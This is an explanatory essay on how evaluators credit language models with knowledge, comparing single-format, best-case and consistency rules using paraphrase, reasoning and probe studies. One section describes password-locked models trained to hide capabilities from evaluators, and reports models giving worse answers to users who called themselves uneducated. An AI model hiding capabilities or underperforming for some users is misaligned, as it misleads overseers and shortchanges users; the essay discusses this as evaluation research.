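# Best-case elicitation and cross-method consistency as rules for crediting language models with knowledge

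## What does it mean to credit a model with knowledge?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a short piece at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes parameters as numerical components that a model learns from data during training and that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The parameters carry traces of many facts about the world, but they aren't labelled, and nobody can look through them to find where a band played its first concert. Researchers who want to know which facts a model has picked up have to test it, usually by asking questions and marking the answers.

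Whether a language model appears to know a fact depends on how researchers ask. A model may produce the fact with one wording and miss it with another, or pick the right answer from a list but fail to produce it unaided. Anyone who reports that a model knows some percentage of a set of facts has therefore adopted a rule, explicitly or not, for turning mixed results into a yes or a no. Knowledge benchmarks (standard sets of questions for comparing models) usually test each fact in one fixed way. Teams that test for dangerous capabilities try many ways and count the best result. Some researchers who study factual accuracy count a fact only if the model gets it right every way they ask. The choice of rule matters in practice. Someone worried that a model could teach a stranger to make a toxin needs to know whether the information can come out at all, while a hospital pharmacist needs the model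 to give correct information however she phrases the question.

### One fact, several routes

The band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses this example in studying how models store and recall facts. Suppose a user enters the prompt, the input to which the model responds, "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" and the model names the Haçienda, another Manchester club. The model may not have stored the fact in its parameters during training, or the fact may be there but this particular question fails to bring it out. Storing a fact in the parameters is called encoding, and producing a fact that the prompt does not contain is called recall. A single wrong answer does not show whether encoding or recall failed.

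A single answer is thin evidence for another reason too. A model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and, in the usual set-up, draws from those probabilities at random, so the same prompt can yield the Boardwalk once and the Haçienda a minute later. Evaluators therefore sample several answers to the same question. Calderon and colleagues sampled eight and graded each question by the share of correct ones,

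$$g = \frac{c}{c+i},$$

where $c$ is the number of correct answers and $i$ the number of incorrect ones. Replies that are neither drop out of the sum. "A club in Manchester", for instance, is true but coarser than the question demands.

An access route is a way of getting a fact out of a model. The table lists six routes to a fact about the Boardwalk. Its figures are invented and cover two imaginary models, with eight trials on each route.

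| Access route | What the evaluator does | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing the source text | Supplies a passage on the band's early days that breaks off just before the venue's name | 8/8 | 7/8 |
| Direct question | Asks where Oasis played its first gig | 6/8 | 2/8 |
| Reverse question | Asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk | 1/8 | 0/8 |
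| Multiple choice | Asks the direct question and lists four venues | 8/8 | 6/8 |
| Question with reasoning | Asks the direct question and lets the model write out intermediate steps first | 7/8 | 4/8 |
| Probe | Reads the model's internal activations | 7/8 | 6/8 |

The passage in the first row omits the venue's name. It is meant to resemble the training text that probably contained the fact, to give the model the best chance of recalling it. The reverse question includes the word "famous" so that it has only one right answer, since lesser-known bands may well have made their debut at the same club. Multiple choice tests recognition, which means picking the answer from alternatives.

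Reasoning before the answer, often called chain of thought, can help for two reasons, which Calderon and colleagues illustrate with a question about a venue from Oasis's early history. The model may recall stored facts about the band's early days in Manchester until the venue's name comes up. Or it may infer the venue from the facts that Oasis formed in Manchester, that the Boardwalk was a well-known club there in the 1990s, and that new bands played early gigs at the club. In the second case, the right answer is an educated guess, and the parameters may never have held the fact itself. Calderon and colleagues therefore exclude reasoning when they test for encoding.

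A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read information from a model's activations, the numbers the model computes between prompt and output. The researcher might train it on right and wrong answers about other bands, then apply it to this one. The probe gives scores rather than answers, so the last row instead counts how often, in eight comparisons, it scores the Boardwalk above a wrong venue.

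Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on additional data, is another access route. A tester could train the model on a few hundred questions about other bands' debuts and then ask about Oasis again. Elicitation is any work to bring out what a model can do, whether by prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning. Under-elicitation is testing that fails to bring out everything the model can do and so underestimates it.

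### The three rules

To get from shares to verdicts, an evaluator needs a threshold $\tau$, the share of sampled answers that must be correct for a route to count as a success. Calderon and colleagues set $\tau = 0.5$, so that a route succeeds when more than half of its answers are right. Write $g(r)$ for the share of correct answers on route $r$, $r_0$ for the one route that a benchmark happens to use, $R$ for the set of routes that the evaluator admits, and $S$ for a stated set of routes that ought to be equivalent. The rules are then:

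- Single-format rule: credit the fact if $g(r_0) > \tau$.
- Best-case rule: credit the fact if $g(r) > \tau$ for some $r$ in $R$. This is the same as $\max_{r \in R} g(r) > \tau$.
- Consistency rule: credit the fact if $g(r) > \tau$ for every $r$ in $S$. This is the same as $\min_{r \in S} g(r) > \tau$.

The three rules give different answers about which models in the table know where Oasis made its debut, even when all six rows are in both $R$ and $S$ and the direct question is $r_0$. Under the single-format rule, Model A gets credit with a score of 0.75, but Model B does not, with 0.25. Under the best-case rule, both get credit because each completes the source text almost always. Under the consistency rule, neither does because both fail on the reverse question.

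The single-format verdict also depends on which format a benchmark's designers chose, perhaps for convenience. Both models would pass with multiple choice and fail with the reverse question. As long as the other two rules also use the chosen format, the single-format result lies between theirs, because a fact that passes under the consistency rule must pass under the single-format rule, and a fact that passes under the single-format rule must pass under the best-case rule.

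"Consistency" on its own means the degree to which a model's answers agree across equivalent routes, whether or not they are right. This is weaker than what the consistency rule requires. A model that wrongly answered "the Haçienda" to every question about the venue of the first gig would be perfectly consistent across those questions, but it would rightly get no credit under the rule.

The choice of threshold raises the same dispute on a smaller scale. If one correct answer in eight counted as a success, Model A would pass on every route in the table, and even the consistency rule would credit it. If success required eight out of eight, Model B would lose its credit even under the best-case rule. Testers of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools, face this problem when an agent tries a task several times. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes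 a ceiling, the tasks an agent solves on at least one attempt, from a floor, the tasks it solves on all of them. In one of its made-up cases, an agent has four attempts at each of ten tasks. It solves nine of the tasks at least once but none on all four attempts, so its ceiling is 90 per cent and its floor is zero. Because these are repeated attempts at the same task, the comparison fits the eight samples within a row of the table better than it fits the different rows. Still, an average over attempts, like an average over routes, would hide whether the system has lost an ability or merely become unreliable in using it.

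All of these rules have support in print, sometimes as definitions of knowledge. The single-format rule is the oldest in this literature. According to *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Petroni and colleagues in 2019 counted a model as knowing a fact if it correctly filled the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is __", and many others followed them. *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, formalizes the rule by saying that a model masters a piece of knowledge if it answers the corresponding question correctly, which assumes that there is only one such question.

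Critics first question that assumption. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) defines knowledge as stored information abstracted from the specific form in which the model encountered it. On this view, knowing that Paris is the capital of France differs from memorising the sentence "Paris is the capital of France". A model that could complete the passage about Oasis but do nothing else with the fact would seem closer to memorising it than knowing it. Calderon and colleagues build the same intuition into their test. They say a model "knows" a fact only if it passes on all four of their questions, a direct and a reverse question in two phrasings each. They make the more modest claim that a model *encodes* a fact if at least one route succeeds, and they allow only two routes, both of which include the source passage. They therefore use "some" and "all" to define two different properties,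 not as competing definitions of one. Their "some" condition is also much narrower than the best-case rule, which can allow reasoning, fine-tuning and anything else the evaluator thinks fair.

The demand for "all" could extend to related facts. *Defining Knowledge* asks whether a model can really know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. A rule that required the second fact for credit with the first would test whether the model draws connections between facts, which is a separate question. The consistency rule stated above covers only different ways of eliciting the same fact.

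### Exhibiting and possessing a capability

The clearest argument for crediting a model with knowledge if it succeeds under at least one prompt comes from safety research, where the usual term is "capability". *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing one. A system *exhibits* a capability if it produces high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself effectively provide the capability. In the paper's example of translating single words from French into English, a prompt that instructs the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not.

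Whether a model exhibits knowledge therefore depends on the prompt used, but it possesses the knowledge if any reasonable prompt elicits it. Model B does not exhibit knowledge of the Boardwalk when asked directly, but it possesses that knowledge if the passage in the first row counts as a reasonable prompt. The multiple-choice prompt, which prints the right name next to three wrong ones, is harder to classify. Greenblatt and colleagues had in mind whole tasks with many inputs each, so applying their terms to a single fact extends them slightly, but possession still follows the best-case rule, with prompts as the admissible routes.

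The two can differ without anyone intending it. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Those models were capable of better answers, which they gave to other users. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability *hidden* from a party, such as the developer or an outside auditor, if some prompt brings it out but that party does not know of the prompt. They deliberately created such cases by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Researchers who work with probes use "hidden knowledge" differently, to mean knowledge that they can measure in a model's internal states and that exceeds what its outputs show.

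On this definition, it is much easier to show that a model has a capability than that it lacks one. One successful prompt shows that the capability is there, but no number of failed prompts can show that it is absent, since, as Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, an untried prompt might still work. The consistency rule makes it easier to refuse credit than to justify it. One failed route is enough to refuse, but no list of successes could cover every way a person might ask about Oasis and the Boardwalk. The rule therefore needs a stated set of routes, and a claim that a model knows something "consistently" means little until the reader has seen that set.

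Possession in this sense covers only what a user could get by prompting. It excludes capabilities that someone could easily bring out by fine-tuning, which matter if outsiders can download the parameters or have permission to train the model further. An evaluator concerned with those outsiders will include fine-tuning in $R$, and may then credit a model that would have failed with prompts only. Bengio and colleagues define capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". Two evaluators can accept that definition and still disagree about Model B because they have different conditions in mind.

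### "Best case" and "worst case"

The best-case rule calls for the same kind of test that safety writers often call worst-case testing, a search for a model's highest capability. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (2025) describes fine-tuning gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, shortly before OpenAI released the model for anyone to download. "Worst case" in the title refers to the consequences for the world if a malicious user did the same. The best-case rule is named for the model's score, which is at its highest in this case, $\max g(r)$.

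"Worst case" can also mean the lowest score across a set of phrasings, $\min g(r)$, which is how an engineer who cares about reliability would naturally use it. The consistency rule compares this score with the threshold. For Model A, the safety team's worst case would be the 8/8 on the source text, while the engineer's would be the 1/8 on the reverse question.

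## How much do scores change when the same fact is asked for differently?

Most published scores for factual knowledge follow the single-format rule, but the format differs greatly between benchmarks. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), one of the most widely used, covers 57 subjects, including history, law and computer science. Each question has four possible answers, and the model only has to pick one. It can score about 25 per cent by guessing, and often more by ruling out options that look wrong.

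*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 short questions with no answer options, so the model has to produce each answer itself. One question asks which university awarded David Hibbett his bachelor's degree, and the correct answer is the University of Massachusetts Amherst. A second language model marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The model under test has no search tool, because with one it would get nearly everything right.

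Even this simple format measures more than recall. The headline figure, called the F1 score, combines the share of all questions that the model gets right ($a$) with the share it gets right among those it attempts ($b$):

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

In the September 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 98.9 per cent of the questions and got 55.9 per cent of those right, for an F1 score of 55.6. Claude Opus 4 attempted only 35.5 per cent and got 54.1 per cent of those right, for an F1 score of 28.3. Claude Opus 4 probably knew fewer of the answers, since a model presumably declines the questions it is least sure of. But it may also have declined some questions it could have answered correctly, and a prompt that required an answer might have narrowed the gap.

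Haas and colleagues' questions are harder than a random sample of facts, so a score of 55 also doesn't mean that a model knows 55 per cent of the facts people ask about. They drew the questions from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 that *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced to challenge the strongest models of the time. From groups of similar questions, they preferred to keep one that three leading models had all answered wrongly, and at the end they discarded questions that all three had answered correctly. This selection makes the set harder, but it also makes it easier to tell strong models apart.

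For almost as long as these tests have existed, researchers have worried that one format misses stored facts. LAMA, the gap-filling test by Petroni and colleagues, dates from 2019. Calderon and colleagues credit a 2020 paper by Jiang and colleagues with the point that the right prompt or context can bring out a fact that had seemed absent. If so, the score on any one prompt is only a lower bound on what a model has stored, ignoring lucky guesses.

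### Rewording the question

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, measured how much multiple-choice results depend on wording. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each of nearly 53,000 questions from MMLU and five other benchmarks, then tested 34 models on every version. They kept the options in the same order and always took the model's most probable answer, so neither option order nor random sampling could change the result. On average, a model chose the same option for all six versions of 70 to 85 per cent of the questions. For the rest, it chose at least two different options, and occasionally all four.

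Rewording also lowered most scores. On MMLU, 28 of the 34 models did worse on the paraphrases than on the original questions, five did about the same and one did better. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation above 0.9 on every benchmark (1 would mean an identical order). Lunardi and colleagues suspect that some models were trained on the older benchmarks and partly memorized the original wording. Their evidence is weak, since the link between a benchmark's age and the number of models that did worse was not statistically significant.

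Some answers may have changed because the paraphrase altered the question. GPT-4o mini was instructed to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way". HellaSwag, one of the six benchmarks, requires a model to choose the best continuation of a passage, so completing the passage could change the question. The benchmarks also test reading comprehension and common sense, so the range of 15 to 30 per cent does not measure factual recall alone.

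A model can also give stable answers without knowing much. Consistency correlated negatively with accuracy among models with up to 15 billion parameters (−0.51) and positively among larger ones (0.79). The six weakest models averaged about 24 per cent and had almost identical scores on each benchmark, as they would if they always chose the same option number.

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let 13 models answer in their own words and took more care over the paraphrases. GPT-4.1-mini wrote them, and the researchers dropped any that shared 80 per cent or more of its words with the original question. GPT-4.1-mini then checked that each paraphrase asked for the same information, and a separate classifier checked that the paraphrase and the original implied each other. People judged about 1,250 of the pairs and agreed that both questions asked exactly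 the same thing in 92 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Two of the four benchmarks, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, test factual knowledge, and TruthfulQA's questions invite common misconceptions. GSM8K and MATH-500 contain maths problems. Each model gave one answer per wording, with no random sampling. Faghih and colleagues measured the mismatch rate, which is the share of questions where the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the different wordings. The table gives some of their results in per cent.

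| Model and benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, most common grade | Mismatch rate | Questions with more than one grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 38.4 | 13.9 | 29.7 |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 16.3 | 19.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, SimpleQA | 1.1 | 0.6 | 21.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 75.1 | 9.1 | 21.0 |
| Qwen-3 1.7B, TruthfulQA | 16.9 | 16.9 | 23.1 | 39.2 |

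GPT-4.1's accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed when the same facts were asked for differently, but its grade changed on one question in seven. The highest mismatch rates (the share of questions whose grade changed) were just above 23 per cent, including one for Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, where its accuracy did not change.

Faghih and colleagues describe this as models alternating between correct and incorrect answers, but the factual benchmarks also have a third grade, "not attempted". Qwen-3 1.7B got 1.1 per cent of the SimpleQA questions right in the original wording and 0.6 per cent by the most common grade, so at most 1.7 points of its 21.8 per cent mismatch can involve a right answer. The remaining 20 points or so are switches between a wrong answer and no answer, which is unstable behaviour but does not involve the model gaining or losing a correct answer. GPT-4.1 declines far fewer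 questions, so its changes are more likely to involve right answers.

The same experiment can be used to compare all three rules, with the different wordings as the routes. The share of questions a model got right in every wording was consistently below its original score, and the share it got right in at least one wording was above it. In some cases, models correctly answered up to an additional 30 per cent of the questions under some paraphrase. Faghih and colleagues take the higher figure as an estimate of the knowledge a model has but does not reliably retrieve, although each extra wording also gives the model another chance to guess.

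They tried to recover this knowledge by having models paraphrase each question themselves before answering it. Six of seven models then got more answers right on part of SimpleQA, but some did so mainly by attempting more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2 to 12.3 per cent, but its wrong answers rose from 39.5 to 68.2 per cent, so it was right on a smaller share of its attempts. GPT-4.1's results are better evidence of stored knowledge, because its correct answers rose from 39.4 to 41.8 per cent with hardly any more wrong ones. Correct answers from the seventh model, GPT-4o, fell from 20.9 to 18.4 per cent.

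### Facts that models encode but cannot recall

A paraphrase study can find that a model misses a fact in some wordings, but when the model misses it in all of them, the fact may or may not be there. Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile to separate those cases. It contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia with ten questions each. One fact concerns Love and Money, a Scottish band that three former members of the group Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. The ten questions are:

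- Two tests of encoding, which supply the Wikipedia text up to Paterson's name. One leaves the model to complete the sentence, and the other ends with a question about the bassist.
- Four tests of knowledge without that text. Two ask for the bassist and two, in the reverse direction, ask for the band. One question in each pair stays close to Wikipedia's wording, while the other sounds more like a person talking.
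- Four tests of recognition, which repeat the knowledge questions with four options.

Gemini-2.5-Pro chose the facts and wrote the questions, under instructions to avoid answers that a reader could guess from the text. Calderon and colleagues used web searches to find questions with more than one possible answer, and discarded a fact if any of its questions failed this check. They then hand-checked 237 facts on which every leading model failed at least one question, and removed 43. In a further sample of 50 facts that three of four models had got wrong, they found three errors, so bad questions cannot explain most of the failures.

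They asked 13 models all ten questions, eight times each, with and without "thinking", their term for any reasoning before the answer. A fact counts as encoded if the model gets one pass, and as known only if it gets all four. The combinations give five "knowledge profiles". The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the models.

| Profile | What the model does | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-4.1 | Gemma3-27B | Gemma3-1B |
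|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Encodes the fact and knows it without thinking | 72.2 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Recall with thinking | Encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking | 14.9 | 21.5 | 10.3 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| Recall failure | Encodes the fact but does not know it even with thinking | 10.9 | 12.2 | 19.6 | 31.6 | 13.0 |
| Encoding failure | Neither encodes nor knows the fact | 1.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 23.1 | 85.2 |
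| Inference without encoding | Fails the encoding tests but knows the fact with thinking | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5 encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent directly and 11 to 12 per cent even with thinking. With thinking turned off, GPT-5 would have made many errors on these questions, but it could have produced most of the missing facts if given the source passage. The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring, which required one success in the encoding tests and four in the knowledge tests. It also depends on taking the facts from Wikipedia, which model developers probably favour as training data. Models might fail to encode many more facts from obscure documents.

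Larger models encode more facts, but they don't necessarily recall them. Among Google's Gemma 3 models, encoding failures fell from 85 per cent at one billion parameters to 23 per cent at 27 billion. Over the same range, recall failures rose from 13 to 32 per cent, because the larger models had encoded many more facts that they could fail to recall. Calderon and colleagues conclude that future gains in factual accuracy may come less from bigger models or more data than from teaching models to use what they have already encoded.

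In the paraphrase studies, rewording a benchmark left the order of the models largely unchanged, but the table shows that letting models think can reverse it. Without thinking, GPT-4.1 recalled more facts than GPT-5, by 65.7 to 61.6 per cent. When the facts that needed thinking were included, GPT-5 led by 83.1 to 76.0 per cent.

### Rare facts and reverse questions

Models have more trouble recalling rare facts than popular ones, even when they have encoded both. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages, using page views as a stand-in for how often a fact appears in training data. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5 per cent of the popular facts and 94.5 per cent of the rare ones, a gap of 5 points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 84.6 per cent of the popular ones and 63.3 per cent of the rare ones, a gap of about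 21 points. Earlier researchers had mostly blamed such failures on a model's limited capacity to store rare facts. That still seems right for small models such as Gemma3-4B, whose encoding gap is much larger, but the strongest models in this study have more difficulty recalling rare facts than encoding them.

The direction of the question also affects scores. A model that has learned "A is B" often fails when it has to start from B and produce A, as the imaginary Model A did with the Boardwalk. Berglund and colleagues named this the "reversal curse". In WikiProfile, 12 of the 13 models did worse on reverse questions. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9 per cent of its encoded facts on direct questions and 74 per cent on reverse ones. The gap remained when Calderon and colleagues included facts the models had not encoded, and when they compared only answers of the same type, such as people or places.

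When the models had four options to choose from, reverse questions were no longer harder than direct ones. Nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models hold the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in reverse, since a model that lacked the reverse link should fail with or without options.

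This result has another possible explanation. A multiple-choice question about the Boardwalk lists "Oasis" among its options, so the model can check each band in turn and use the link it learned in the original direction, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, without having a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis. Options can also give away part of the answer. In the reverse question about Love and Money, one wrong option is Friends Again, which the question names as the founders' former band, so the model can rule it out. The multiple-choice results are therefore good evidence that the fact is somewhere in the model, but weaker evidence that it is there in both directions.

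### Stable averages, unstable answers

Calderon and colleagues seem to contradict the paraphrase studies on the effect of phrasing. They compared wording close to Wikipedia's with more natural wording in 104 statistical tests, covering 13 models with and without thinking and four pairs of questions. After they corrected for the number of tests, none showed a significant difference.

Those tests compared overall success rates. Imagine a model that answers 100 questions in two wordings and gets 70 right in each, but only 60 of the same questions right in both. Ten answers are right only in the first wording and ten only in the second. Write $n_1$ and $n_2$ for these two numbers and $N$ for the number of questions. Then

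$$\text{change in accuracy} = \frac{n_2-n_1}{N}, \qquad \text{share of answers that flip} = \frac{n_1+n_2}{N}.$$

Accuracy does not change here, but 20 per cent of the answers flip. A test for a change in accuracy would not detect flips that cancel out, however many questions the researchers added. Qwen-3 1.7B's accuracy on TruthfulQA, for example, stayed at 16.9 per cent while almost a quarter of its grades changed. Calderon and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with the finding that individual answers flip, and also with small changes in average accuracy. With 2,150 facts and a success rate around 70 per cent, a two-point difference between wordings would not be significant even in a single test of two independent samples, and the average accuracy of Faghih and colleagues' models on SimpleQA moved by less than 2.5 points.

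Lunardi and colleagues found larger changes, mostly downward, which may have a different cause. If models remember the original wording of old benchmarks, any paraphrase will tend to lower their scores. WikiProfile's questions were new, so neither phrasing had that advantage, although one stayed closer to Wikipedia's text.

How often answers flip also depends on how researchers collect them. Suppose a model gives the Boardwalk a probability of 52 per cent in one wording and 48 per cent in another, with the Haçienda taking the rest. If researchers always take the most likely answer, they will record a right answer for the first wording and a wrong one for the second, even though the model was close to undecided both times. Sampling several answers shows how close the choice was, but with a pass mark of 0.5 the two wordings can still get opposite verdicts. Some of the instability that Faghih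 and colleagues measured may come from such near-ties, but one answer per wording is not enough to tell how much.

Because WikiProfile shows no phrasing effect, an evaluator's choice between its two phrasings would make little difference to a model's overall score. The answer to a particular question can still change when it is reworded. A hospital pharmacist asking about one drug might get a correct answer with one phrasing and a wrong answer with the other, even if the model's average score is the same for both.

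### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Letting a model reason before it answers can change the result more than any rewording of the question. This is surprising for facts such as the venue of a band's first gig, which require no calculation or chain of deductions. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) studied this effect in three models whose reasoning users can switch on and off, so the stored knowledge is the same in both conditions. The study used the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from simple templates, and sampled up to 100 answers to each question.

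Their measure, pass@$k$, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. If each answer is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that answers a question correctly once in a hundred attempts on average has a pass@1 of 1 per cent but a pass@100 of 63 per cent. Pass@100 applies the best-case rule to repeated attempts, so it counts answers that a user would hardly ever see.

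Reasoning raised pass@$k$ for all three models on both sets of questions. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, it nearly doubled pass@$k$ at some higher values of $k$. The gap often widened as $k$ grew. It should have shrunk if reasoning only boosted right answers that were already fairly likely, because enough attempts without reasoning would find those too. Gekhman and colleagues conclude that reasoning brings out facts that are practically out of reach without it. They found no sign that it helped more with the complex questions in SimpleQA Verified than with the simple ones, but there were too few complex questions to be sure.

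They then tested one of the models, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to find the cause. First they replaced its reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. On SimpleQA Verified, this filler raised the share of first attempts that were right from 20.6 per cent without reasoning to 26.2 per cent, and on EntityQuestions from 45.7 to 55.4 per cent. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the benefit did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. The extra text seems to let the model do extra computation that does not depend on what the words mean. More filler helped only up to a point, about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) on SimpleQA Verified, and it never matched real reasoning.

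The rest of the benefit seems to come from related facts. Without reasoning, Gemini-2.5-Flash gave the wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and arrived at Birendra. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the reasoning, removed any statement that gave Birendra as the answer, and gave the model the rest with reasoning switched off. The model then answered correctly, but failed when given filler of the same length instead. Across both sets of questions, lists of related facts helped considerably more than filler.

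It is debatable whether this is strictly recall. The model may have stored the sequence of kings but not the fact that Birendra was the tenth, and worked the answer out from other facts. The lists could also still contain the right name, because Gekhman and colleagues removed only statements that explicitly linked it to the question. Some of the gain could then come from the model picking out a name already in front of it, which is closer to recognition than recall.

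Calderon and colleagues have separate evidence that recall plays a larger part than inference. In models trained to reason, thinking rescued 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model had encoded but did not know directly, and less than 20 per cent of those it had not encoded. Inference could account for some of this difference, since a model that lacks a fact probably lacks related facts too. But for questions this simple, better recall is more likely. Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It reduced Gemini-3-Pro's gap between popular and rare facts from about 21 points to 12.5, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2.

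Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts recalled during reasoning. On EntityQuestions, 71.1 per cent of answers were right when all those facts were true, but 32.2 per cent were right when at least one was false. Hard questions probably produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answers, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The difference was smaller but remained. When they simulated keeping only attempts that recalled facts and got them all right, accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rose from 27.9 to 31.3 per cent.

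Reasoning makes some models more consistent and others less so. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, models trained to reason gave the right answer more consistently across eight samples when they used thinking. Most of the Gemma 3 models, which reasoned only because they were prompted to, became more likely to get at least one answer right but less likely to get nearly all of them right. When Lunardi and colleagues prompted models to reason, accuracy typically rose by less than 3 per cent and consistency across paraphrases fell by about 7 per cent. Faghih and colleagues switched the built-in reasoning of the Qwen-3 models on and off and found that it improved both accuracy and consistency. Training may explain the difference, though the models also differ in size and in many other ways.

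By default, even models trained to reason recall less than they can. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four such models on two sets of factual questions, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction improved their recall, although they do not need it for mathematics or programming. Further training that rewarded correct answers to factual questions improved models' use of the knowledge they had stored.

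## Does an answer that only a probe can read count as knowledge?

Rewording a question or letting a model reason changes what the model writes. A probe instead reads the model's activations, so it can identify the right answer when the output is wrong. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that answers "yes" to "Is Sting a police officer?" with a probability of 0.70. A probe on the same model gives that answer a 0.9 probability of being incorrect.

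To train such a probe, a researcher feeds the model a question together with a candidate answer and records the activations at one layer, one of the successive stages of computation between input and output. The result is a long list of numbers, $h$. The researcher repeats this for many answers whose correctness is already known, then fits a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

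comes out high for right answers and low for wrong ones. The model's own parameters stay as they were. If the probe then separates right from wrong answers to new questions, the activations must contain something that goes along with being right. Researchers disagree about whether that something is knowledge of the fact.

### Scoring answers from outside and inside

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a definition of knowledge that works for outputs and activations alike. Take the plausible answers to a question, pair every correct one with every incorrect one, and count the pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. If $A$ is the set of correct answers, $B$ the set of incorrect ones and $S$ the method of scoring, the model's knowledge on question $q$ is

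$$K_q = \frac{\text{number of pairs } (a,b) \text{ with } S(q,a) > S(q,b)}{|A|\times|B|}.$$

The two main output-based scores are the probability that the model would generate the answer, with or without an adjustment for length, and the probability that it would call the answer correct when shown it. An internal score comes from a probe. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if the internal method gives a higher average than every output-based method, by a statistically significant margin.

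In one of their real examples, they asked Gemma 2 9B "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus and the answer is Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table shows the scores of three of the candidate answers.

| Candidate | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
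| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| $K_q$ for these three | 0/2 = 0 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 2/2 = 1 |

Pairing the right answer with each of the two wrong ones gives two pairs. The model gets both pairs wrong when scored on what it would generate. When it judges the answers, it rates Volvo Buses above BMW but level with BMW Group, and a tie scores zero. The probe gets both pairs right, even though it gave the right answer a probability below one half, because only the order counts. With all six candidates in the original example, two of them right, the scores are 3/8 for generation, 5/8 for judgment and 8/8 for the probe.

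The study covered Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, open models whose activations anyone can read. Gekhman and colleagues asked each model about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact: who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product and which label represents a musician. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and used a language model from a different family to mark them. When the samples didn't include the reference answer, they added it by hand.

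The probe scored higher than every output-based method for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The average relative gap was 40 per cent, equivalent to, for example, a $K$ of 0.7 from the probe against 0.5 from the best output method. The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, largely because Llama was comparatively good at judging answers. The gap therefore depends on which output methods the researchers tried. A better prompt for judging answers could shrink it and a better probe could widen it, so 40 per cent is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

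For 56 per cent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9 per cent of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never generated it. The figure falls to 7.2 per cent when the model must also have given the right answer a probability below 1 per cent. Luck cannot explain much of this, because the questions about spouses drew more than 200 wrong answers each on average, and a probe that ranked names at random would almost never put the right one first.

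The definition averages $K_q$ over all paraphrases of a question and counts knowledge of a fact as perfect only if every pair is in the right order in every paraphrase. That would apply the consistency rule to wordings. To save computation, the study used one wording per fact, so even its perfect scores cover only that wording. A probe that ranks the right spouse first in one wording might rank the same name third in another.

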